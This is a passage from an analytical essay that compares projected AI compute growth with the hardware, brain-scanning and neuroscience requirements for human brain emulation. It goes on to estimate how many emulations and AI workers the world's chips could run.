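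Money may run short sooner. The Carnegie Endowment puts spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, and worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. According to Epoch AI, this investment already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. IEEE ComSoc (2026), citing Bank of America, reports that these companies raised more than $300 billion in debt in part of 2026, compared with $136 billion in 2025. It also warns that much of the industry's revenue circulates among the same few companies, since chipmakers sell to cloud companies, which rent the chips to AI developers they have invested in.

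Suppose the world spends $1 trillion on compute in 2027 and compute is to grow fourfold a year after that. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, spending has to grow 2.7-fold a year, to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that the world could afford this only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

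If spending stopped growing, the stock of AI chips would keep growing, but more slowly. If sales stayed at 11.3 million H100-equivalents a quarter from the end of 2026, the cumulative total sold would rise by 85% in 2027 and 46% in 2028.

### The Roadmap's dates against what was built

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap used hardware trends from before 2008 to estimate when each level of emulation would become feasible. One set of estimates assumes the use of the fastest supercomputer available at the time.

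| Level | FLOP/s | Expected year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | Frontier, 2022 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | Not yet |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | Not yet |

Scientific supercomputers therefore reached the spiking level three years late. The roadmap also called for about 10 petabytes of memory at that level, and El Capitan has a little over half of that.

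Whether AI clusters are ahead of the roadmap's schedule depends on which of their circuits are counted. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s in 2024, with an advertised peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. A straight line between the roadmap's dates for spiking networks and electrophysiology puts a machine of that speed in 2026, so Colossus was two years early. But brain simulations have to run mostly on a chip's general-purpose cores. Colossus reaches only 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on those, which the same line places in 2022, making it two years late. Its successor, Colossus 2, is the largest AI data centre in the world, and its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents would have a peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a seventh of the electrophysiology level.

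The roadmap also estimated that a million dollars would buy enough hardware for a spiking network in 2042. At the end of 2025, a million dollars of AI chips delivered about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s at peak on 16-bit numbers. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, the same money will buy the required 10^18 FLOP/s in early 2032, a decade earlier than the roadmap estimated. But a million dollars of H100s (38 chips) delivers only 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s on general-purpose cores, which moves the date to 2040. Those chips also hold only 3 terabytes in memory, while an emulation without pruning needs about 3.5 petabytes. Even if memory per dollar also improved by 49% a year, a million dollars would not buy that much until about 2043.

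After 18 years, the roadmap's hardware dates are still roughly right for the kind of computing an emulation needs. Those dates assume a budget of a million dollars, which has unexpectedly become small. Companies now spend tens of thousands of times as much on AI chips in a single quarter, and this spending has brought forward the date of the first suitable machine much more than falling chip prices have.

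### The memory wall

Chips' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their ability to move data, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* estimates that peak arithmetic speed grew roughly 60,000-fold over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold. Connections between chips have improved even less.

| | Growth per two years | Growth over ten years |
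|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 243 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 10 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 | 5 |

Without pruning, an event-driven brain emulation needs about 23,000 H100s for its arithmetic, but at three spikes per neuron per second it may need as many as 109,000 to move its synapse data. After ten more years of these trends, about 95 chips could do the arithmetic, but moving the data could still take more than 10,000, which would leave almost all of their arithmetic circuits idle.

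The growth formula needs a correction for this. Chips' arithmetic capacity has grown 1.73-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 1.26-fold. If the world's total arithmetic capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips keep to these trends, total memory bandwidth grows only 1.8-fold. The number of bandwidth-limited emulations that the world's chips could run would then double every 14 months instead of every nine. Over ten years, a forecast that counted only FLOP/s would overestimate their number about 23-fold.

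Recent chips have improved faster than the 20-year average. According to Wing VC, low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold between Nvidia's A100 and Rubin, about six years apart. Memory bandwidth rose 11-fold, or about 2.2-fold every two years, so it fell further behind arithmetic. Memory capacity, which sets the minimum size of an emulation, has also improved faster than the memory wall suggests. A Blackwell Ultra chip holds 3.6 times as much data as an H100, while Blackwell chips do about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

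Memory bandwidth also limits AI models, but serving many users at once partly relieves the limit. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (2023) describes a model with 1.6 terabytes of parameters running on 20 H100s. Producing one token for one user takes 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic, but reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. If each reading serves 500 users, the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading.

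Emulations of different people could not share data this way, because each person has different synapses. Fresh copies of one person could share some, because their wiring would be the same at first. A cluster might store that wiring once and keep only each copy's changes. This would save storage space but little bandwidth, since the copies would have different thoughts and their neurons would fire at different times. Their wiring would also diverge as they learned.

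The memory wall slows a single AI worker more than it limits the number of workers. In Epoch AI's model of inference, the speed at which chips can generate tokens rises with the cube root of their memory bandwidth. Eight times the bandwidth therefore only doubles the speed, and the usual 1.6-fold increase over two years adds 17%. Speculative decoding, a software technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, can double the speed at no extra cost.

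Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is only one year of data, and new hardware designs with more memory may not always bring such a large gain. Still, it is good evidence that the memory wall has not so far held back the number of AI workers.

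### Better algorithms and hungrier tasks

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given result. In the best-known measurement, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is about a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

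Only part of this gain reduces the compute needed to run a model. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, and developers who want the best result from a given budget increase both in proportion. If training needs 2.8 times less compute, the number of parameters falls by only the square root of that, about 1.7-fold, and so does the compute per token.

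Prices have fallen much faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. Developers have cut prices partly by training small models on the output of large ones and by making inference more efficient. Some of the fall reflects lower profit margins, and some cheap models may do better on the benchmarks than in ordinary work. The 900-fold rate is no guide to the long run, because two years at that rate would make a task almost a million times cheaper.

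The same companies also use more computation for each task. GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times as many tokens to do an hour of human work as Aschenbrenner had assumed a year earlier. If GPT-6 Astra's price reflects the computation it uses, a day of its work takes about 1.5 times as much as a day of GPT-5's. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than supply (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, even though a record number of new chips arrived.

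Whether c rises or falls therefore depends on whether the forecast is for workers of fixed ability or for the best available. For fixed ability, take the slowest measured fall in price, 9-fold a year. Chip prices account for about 1.5 of that, so the computation per worker falls about 6-fold. In the growth formula, with natural logarithms:

- Workers of fixed ability: 0.92 for hardware + 1.79 for computation per worker = 2.71, or 15-fold growth a year
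- The best available workers: 0.92 for hardware − 0.41 for computation per worker = 0.51, or 1.7-fold growth a year

| What the forecast counts | Growth of usable hardware | Change in computation per mind | Growth of population per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available AI workers | 2.5 | × 1.5 | 1.7 |
| AI workers with constant computation | 2.5 | none | 2.5 |
| AI workers of fixed ability, slowest price fall | 2.5 | ÷ 6 | 15 |
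| AI workers of fixed ability, fastest price fall | 2.5 | ÷ 600 | 1,500 |
| Emulations limited by memory bandwidth | 1.8 | none | 1.8 |

The top row is the least certain, since it rests on two models and their list prices. If half of GPT-6 Astra's price increase were extra profit, its computation per workday would be about a tenth lower than GPT-5's, and the population would grow 2.8-fold a year. The general pattern is more reliable, with last year's kind of worker multiplying quickly and the newest kind multiplying slowly until it needs less computation. Forecasters who apply the growth rate of last year's workers to the newest ones will overestimate how many of the most capable workers exist at any time.

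Training runs have grown more slowly than the stock in recent years. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. This is only about 31 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4, which was released three and a half years earlier, so the increase between the two models was about 2.7-fold a year. Many of the newest models have no estimate, so larger runs may exist. But the figures are consistent with a shift of chips from training towards experiments and inference, which raises f for AI workers.

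### What emulations could gain from software

Most of the methods that made language models more efficient find a better design or a better-trained network. An emulation can't use them because it has to copy a design that evolution and one person's life have already fixed. It can still benefit from faster simulation methods. The standard cortex benchmark ran around a thousand times faster in 2023 than in 2014, or a little over twofold a year from hardware and software together. The largest remaining software savings for a whole brain are event-driven updates and pruning. Each can happen only once, and the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s already includes both.

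Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger system, could save far more hardware. A network with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each would fit on 125 H100s, 200 times fewer than the 25,000 in the central estimate for an emulation, though nobody knows whether 10 trillion parameters would be enough. Further copies would need even less hardware, because they could share the same parameters, as users of a language model do.

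Training such a network on the emulation's words and actions alone would be impractical. At 8.4 tokens per second, a person thinks about 265 million tokens a year, so producing the 10 trillion tokens that Davidson assumed for GPT-4 would take 38,000 subjective years. Running the emulation on 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million per subjective year. Developers could instead start with a language model that has general knowledge and use the emulation only to teach it one person's character. That would need much less data, but the result would resemble the language model trained on a diary, though with a much longer record of the person.

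The emulation's internal activity is a richer source of data. It would provide around 86 billion spikes a second, and its operators could stimulate any neuron, reset the brain to its earlier state and try again. Neuroscientists lack such data for living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that even for the roundworm, a network without built-in biology would need almost ten times as many neural recordings as exist to be highly predictive. They expect that recording individual cells across the human brain will never be feasible. Because distillation therefore needs data from a running emulation, it can make later emulations cheaper but can't help build the first.

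A distilled network would also be a simulation of the person under the definitions used here, unless it kept the brain's causal dynamics at some level of detail. It might match the original in every test but lack a memory that no test covered. It could also respond like the person today but learn differently over the following years. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that behaviour alone cannot confirm that a model works like a brain, and that different parameters can often produce the same recordings.

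A more cautious method is to replace only parts of the emulation. For example, developers could train a small network to imitate a five-compartment neuron and keep every connection as it was. The result might still count as an emulation at a coarser level of detail, but it would save only arithmetic. The synapses would fill as much memory as before, and memory sets the number of chips. Replacing whole brain regions would save memory too, but would lose track of the individual synapses that may hold the person's memories. Operators could at least measure how far each replacement drifted from the full emulation, which nobody can do with a living person.

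### AI workers that improve AI

AI workers can do research on algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a standard model from growth economics:

**growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)**

A is software efficiency, L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder research becomes as efficiency rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, and A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles each time labour doubles.

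Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With r = 2, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months. With r = 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work.

The main objection is that research also needs experiments. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and Epoch AI (2025) discusses this need as central to the debate over an intelligence explosion. Experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, each has the exponent λ/2, and with compute fixed, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. If a laboratory needs a fixed amount of compute for every idea it tests, extra workers eventually add nothing.

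Supporters of a fast loop can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. A laboratory that needs half as much compute to train a given model can train it twice as often. This reply is strongest for ideas that researchers can test on small models, and weaker for methods that only show their value at the largest scale, because that scale keeps growing.

The choice of input also changes the estimate of r. If training efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year while research compute quadruples, r is about 0.7. If the relevant input is instead the number of researchers, and that number doubles each year, r is about 1.5. These are rough illustrations that combine an efficiency trend from 2012 to 2023 with later growth in compute, but the same efficiency trend gives an r below the threshold with the first input and above it with the second.

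Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, had been doubling about every month. This can't last long, since six more doublings from $600 a day would bring each researcher's spending to $38,400 a day. Spending also measures research input rather than output. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August, which brings total hours to 4.1 times the human hours. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a human's, and labour and compute mattered equally, research would go about twice as fast on the same compute. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth as much, research would go about 14% faster. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and often step in during longer tasks, which suggests that the actual speed is well below double.

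The 1.8-fold gain in agent work per unit of arithmetic is consistent with a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but Li's estimate does not separate software from hardware or measure AI's contribution. Chips, however, have become scarcer relative to AI labour. GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while the price of AI labour of a given quality kept falling, so each experiment costs more relative to the labour that designs it. Agents also use the same chips as experiments and services for paying customers, so a laboratory that adds agents has to take compute from one or the other. AI could ease the shortage by helping to improve chips, but this part of the loop is slower because new designs still depend on the packaging and memory factories that already limit supply.

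## When the first human emulation could run, and why the order of arrival matters

If five-compartment neuron models are detailed enough, a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and several companies already own far more. It would also need a scan of a human brain that shows every synapse, and rules for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change over time. Nobody has such a scan or such rules for any mammal, and forecasts of the first human emulation range from the 2030s to the next century. The order in which the chips, scan and rules arrive will largely decide whether the first emulation runs alone or with thousands of copies.

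### Scanning a brain

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. People have to proofread the map because the software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one.

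Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of the roundworm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are larger and have more branches. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, and calculates that a human connectome would have to cost one cent per neuron to fit a budget of a billion dollars. At the historical rate, getting from $1,000 to one cent would take almost 90 years, so getting there sooner would require automation to cut costs faster.

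It may be about to do so. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what a mouse connectome would take. Twenty electron microscopes would run for five years, imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough, because of three advances:

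- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel to about 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses.
- E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring neurons easy to tell apart.
- PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90 to $260 million. If imaging stayed at its original price, a mouse connectome would still cost $290 to $560 million, so Schons's lower figure also depends on cheaper imaging.

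A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. Wellcome's plan for the mouse would use 100 microscope-years, so the same method would take about 300,000 for a human. The LessWrong essay behind the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s suggests that expansion microscopy could reduce this to about 16,000 microscope-years, for around $4 billion. That would require combining the best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes, which don't yet show enough detail. Schons extrapolates from the mouse and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

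Both estimates assume that proofreading needs almost no people. PATHFINDER processes about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, so a human brain would take it 18 billion hours. If a person had to supervise throughout, the supervision would take nine million working years. Storage looks more manageable. The raw images would fill 1 to 3 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and the best compression methods could shrink them up to 128-fold.

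### Learning the rules

A connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving neuron fires (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Zanichelli and colleagues describe a roundworm experiment in which researchers activated individual neurons and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

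Modellers usually fill these gaps by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way. But no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, and the largest in mice cover about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their shape and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

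The rules for fast signals are the easier part, since researchers have tested the equations for a neuron's voltage for decades. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days. Microscopy that shows synapses in full detail destroys the tissue, so nobody can use it on the same synapse before and after learning. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at chosen moments and measure their molecules, though each neuron could be measured only once. By the LessWrong essay's estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need to work out the rules.

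Much of this work would only need to be done once. People's brains differ mostly in their wiring, so the same rules might work for everyone with modest adjustments, but each new person would need a new scan.

### What the animal models can do

The fruit fly is the furthest along. FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly's brain published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and took 33 person-years to proofread. A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system followed, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A first version came out in 2025, and *Cell* published it in September 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the map has 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years to proofread. Both projects needed about half an hour per neuron, so the savings expected from PATHFINDER have not yet appeared in a whole-brain map.

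The standard model built on FlyWire is very simple. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times one constant, the only value they adjusted. The model still matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming, which is good evidence that wiring alone explains some fly behaviour. But its neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out learning and hormones.

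In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the procedure, which repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. A program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
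4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems acknowledges that it chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, that the visual system barely affects what the fly does, and that learning is largely missing.

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, nevertheless appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the virtual body's controllers can already make it walk and groom, so even random signals could produce fly-like behaviour. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity in living flies. A simpler first test, which Eon's account doesn't report, would be to scramble the connectome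 and see whether the virtual fly still finds its food.

The male fly's connectome led to another wave of demonstrations in September, in which virtual flies played video games and controlled a robot. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with published code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had overlearned one track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task even if the wiring had been different.

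Even complete success in emulating flies would be limited evidence about emulating people. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives most of the flies' behavior, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex.

The zebrafish may offer a better test of the rules. Researchers recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. Schons reports that they expected to finish its connectome in 2026. Researchers could then build a model from the wiring and compare its activity directly with the larva's recorded activity.

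### Forecasts of the first human emulation

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, the required level of detail is drawn from a distribution centred on the electrophysiology level of the 2008 roadmap, and the hardware budget is between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning begins within 30 years and takes around ten years to succeed. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more widely. The first emulation runs once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

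In half of the successful scenarios, the first human emulation could run by 2064. But in 20% of all scenarios computers never become good enough, so the model's overall probability of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%. The result also depends on the curve fitted to computing costs. The main version uses an S-curve, which eventually levels off but follows the rapid recent progress more closely. A steady exponential fitted to the whole history predicts slower progress in the coming decades and moves the median to 2115.

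Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and the one about hardware is now out of date. Hardware is the last input to arrive in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But the 10,000 to 40,000 H100s needed for an emulation with five compartments per neuron cost roughly $260 million to $1 billion, which is already within the assumed budget. Unless an emulation needs much more detail than that, hardware will not arrive last. Neuroscience probably will, since it arrives last about four times as often as scanning in the remaining scenarios.

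Schons forecasts, from technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers, that a convincing emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish is three to eight years away. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could slip by 20 to 50 years. The budget for a human emulation assumes that costs keep falling, since it is lower than Schons's estimate for a human scan at current equipment prices.

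The first human model on this timeline would combine data from many brains and wouldn't preserve anyone's personality or memories. An emulation of a particular person would come later. The Allen Institute also estimates three to eight years for the small animals and "a few decades" for humans, but one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, so its estimate is hardly independent.

The LessWrong essay instead estimates how long the physical work would take once human-level AI could do all the thinking. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and the team would then have to test its rules on at least one whole mouse brain before scanning a human. The work would take around six months if everything worked the first time and the team spent about $10 billion on equipment, but the essay considers more than a year more likely. Since it also expects human-level AI well before the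 2040s, it concludes that human emulations will almost certainly come second.

| Forecast | Basis | First human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, main version | Random scenarios, S-curve for computing | Median 2064, middle half 2053 to 2080 |
| Sandberg, exponential version | Random scenarios, steady long-run trend | Median 2115, middle half 2101 to 2129 |
| Schons | Trends and expert conversations | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
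| LessWrong essay | Physical steps after human-level AI | At least about a year after human-level AI |

Schons doubts that AI would shorten the work so much, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. The disagreement is mainly about how many attempts the work would take. If each round of measuring neurons, testing a mouse and correcting the rules takes a year, emulation would arrive one year after human-level AI if the first round succeeds, and ten years after if it takes ten rounds. Ten years seems more realistic for a field that still has no faithful emulation of a worm. A mistake in the human scan would cause an especially long delay, because a team that discovered it had failed to record an important molecule would have to start again with another brain.

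### The case for an earlier date

The strongest reason to expect an emulation sooner is that so little effort has gone into building one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The scan would cost $4 billion, about what the largest American technology companies spend in two days. A project with even 1% of their budget could run in parallel many experiments that laboratories now run one after another.

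AI could also take over most of the work that isn't physical. Software already traces neurons well, and AI workers could design experiments and write simulation code. The fly model is another reason for optimism, because it predicted so much after its makers had adjusted only one number. If a model of human neurons needs similarly little adjustment, finding the rules might take a million measurements instead of 100 million.

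An emulation in the 2030s is possible if human-level AI arrives early in the decade and someone then pays for a large project. That funding may be harder to get, because AI workers would already be doing much of the work that investors might want from emulations. If either condition fails, the earliest plausible date seems to be the late 2040s.

### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common argument that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to develop, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. They will then have little computing capacity left for copies, so the population of AIs can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

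Suppose instead that the software is hard because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. Computers keep improving in the meantime, so by the time researchers reach the last insight, the world has far more hardware than one system needs. This overhang allows many copies to start at once. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the arrival would be gradual if it came early and sudden if it came late.

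Language models have exposed a gap in the first half of the argument. Their developers did spend close to the most they could afford, but the cluster that trains a model can then run many copies of it, 300,000 in Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. Emulations may not have this advantage, because their builders would copy an existing brain instead of training a new one.

The second half applies to emulations more directly. In 2010, Sandberg hoped that speeding up work on scanning and neuroscience would make hardware the last input to be ready and avoid a sudden arrival. But *Why early singularities are softer* warns that emulation could be held up by the neuroscience and end up with the same overhang as AI. That now looks more likely.

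### How many copies could start at once

In the population formula, N = C × f / (c × s), the order of arrival determines how large C is when f first rises above zero. Suppose the scan and the rules were ready at the end of 2026, when about 40 million H100-equivalents should be running, and operators devoted 1% of them to emulations running in real time. Then C × f would be 400,000 chips, s would be 1, and N would depend on how much detail an emulation needs.

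| Detail required | H100s per emulation | Emulations on 1% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments per neuron | 20,000 | 20 |
| 500 compartments per neuron | 230,000 | 1.7 |
| The roadmap's electrophysiology level | 77 million | 0.005 |

In the bottom row, hardware arrives last. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it could run the first emulation in the early 2030s. The same share could run two emulations a year later and about 16 after three years. Running the first emulation slowly could make the date earlier, as long as the chips had enough memory to hold it.

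In the top row, the hardware is ready and the other inputs are late. Each year of delay multiplies the number of copies that can start on the first day. If the hardware becomes sufficient for one emulation d years before the last input arrives, and usable hardware grows by a factor of g each year, that number is g^d. The table compares slow growth of 1.3-fold a year with the current rates for emulations that depend on memory bandwidth (1.8-fold) and on arithmetic (2.5-fold).

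| Years of delay | g = 1.3 | g = 1.8 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 98 |
| 10 | 14 | 357 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 190 | 127,000 | 91 million |

The right-hand column is unrealistic over 20 years, because the money and electricity for chip production would run out first. But even with slow growth, a 20-year delay would allow almost 200 copies. If operators then raised the emulations' share of the stock from 1% to 10%, they could run ten times as many.

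Owners would divert their chips to emulations only if emulations were worth the cost. Sandberg therefore measures the overhang by the number of emulations that a million dollars can run, because emulations would start to compete with human workers at about one per million dollars. By that measure there is no overhang yet, since a million dollars can run only about 1/500 of an emulation. If current trends continue, it could run one around 2043 and about seven in 2048, which would be a modest overhang near Schons's date for the first human model.

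In the top quarter of scenarios in Sandberg's model, a million dollars is enough to run billions of emulations. These extremes deserve little weight. At the 95th percentile, a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second in 2100, but by a physical limit Sandberg cites, a kilogram of matter can process only about 10^50 bits per second.

Whether the scan or the rules come last affects who gets copied. If the scan comes last, the first thousand emulations might all be copies of one person, because each additional person would take about another year to scan and possibly cost tens of billions of dollars. If the rules come last, laboratories could already have scans of several people and start copies of them all at once.

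The order also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, emulated mice would run for years while people waited for larger computers. If the neuroscience comes last, Sandberg expects that a breakthrough could come after a long period without visible progress, when most people had stopped paying attention. Working mouse emulations would still be a useful warning, but with AI doing the research, human emulations might follow only months later.

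## Projected populations of emulations and AI workers compared

Even if the scan and the rules were ready today, 1% of the world's chips could run only about 20 human emulations. The same chips could run enough AI workers to do the jobs of almost six million people. Growth in the compute stock multiplies both numbers equally, so emulations will stay far behind unless they need much less hardware than they do now. Forecasts in which digital minds outnumber people within a few decades are therefore almost entirely about AI systems.

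### What 100 million chips could run

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 100 million H100-equivalents will be running around the end of 2027. No human emulation is likely to exist by then, but the round number makes the comparison easy. The projection uses these inputs:

- Share of the stock running minds: 1%, or 1 million chips
- Emulations: 20,000 chips each, in real time
- AI instances: 8 to 16 chips to hold one copy of a leading model, which is an assumption
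- AI workers: 14.6 per chip, the ratio in Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 chips

| What the chips run | On 1% of the stock | On the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations | 50 | 5,000 |
| AI instances | 62,500 to 125,000 | 6 to 12 million |
| AI workers, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 1.9 million | 190 million |
| AI workers, Epoch AI | 15 million | 1.5 billion |

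The third row uses the post's ratio of 15 digital employees per eight-chip server. AI workers far outnumber instances because each instance serves many users at once. At Epoch AI's ratio, one instance does the work of 120 to 230 people.

The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run about 290,000 AI workers. An emulation that never slept could fill three eight-hour jobs, so the AI workers would do roughly 100,000 times as much work. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, they would do over 5,000 times as much. The comparison covers only tasks that AI can already do, but a good emulation could do any desk job the person it was copied from could.

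Fighter's World's *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?* criticises Epoch AI's method for holding its inputs fixed and proposes adding factors such as how reliably AI completes each task. Accounting for reliability would lower the estimated number of AI workers wherever people have to redo failed work, but it could hardly close a gap this large.

### What eight billion emulations would take

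Matching the human population with emulations would take 160 trillion chips. If each mind needed only 10^15 FLOP/s, or about one chip, eight billion minds would take about eight billion chips. The table compares the two cases, assuming H100s that draw 700 watts and cost $26,000 each.

| | 20,000 chips per mind | One chip per mind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160 trillion | 8 billion |
| Power | 1.1 × 10^17 watts | 5.6 × 10^12 watts |
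| Equivalent to | 64% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.6 times world electricity output |
| Price of the chips | $4 × 10^18 | $210 trillion |

Each chip draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. At that rate, the one-chip minds would need three times the world's electricity output, which is about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 3.4 terawatts on average. The emulations would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. By comparison, eight billion human brains run on 0.16 terawatts.

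The one-chip column applies better to human-level AI than to emulations, because an emulation could fit in one H100's memory only if distillation shrank it 25,000-fold.

Even if eight billion full emulations could use all of today's electricity supply, engineers would have to cut each one's power from 14 megawatts to about 430 watts. Compute per watt has been improving by about 34% a year, and at that rate the reduction would take 36 years.

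AI workers need much less. At Epoch AI's ratio, eight billion of them would take about 550 million chips, which would draw 11% of the world's electricity. That share falls to 1% if a workday takes 240,000 tokens, the number a person thinks in a day, and rises to 33% if it takes 8 million. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also identifies tokens per unit of work as the poorly measured variable. In its revised estimate, AI output equivalent to half the world's labour would need much less electricity than first calculated, but still a significant amount.

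### How many years of growth that requires

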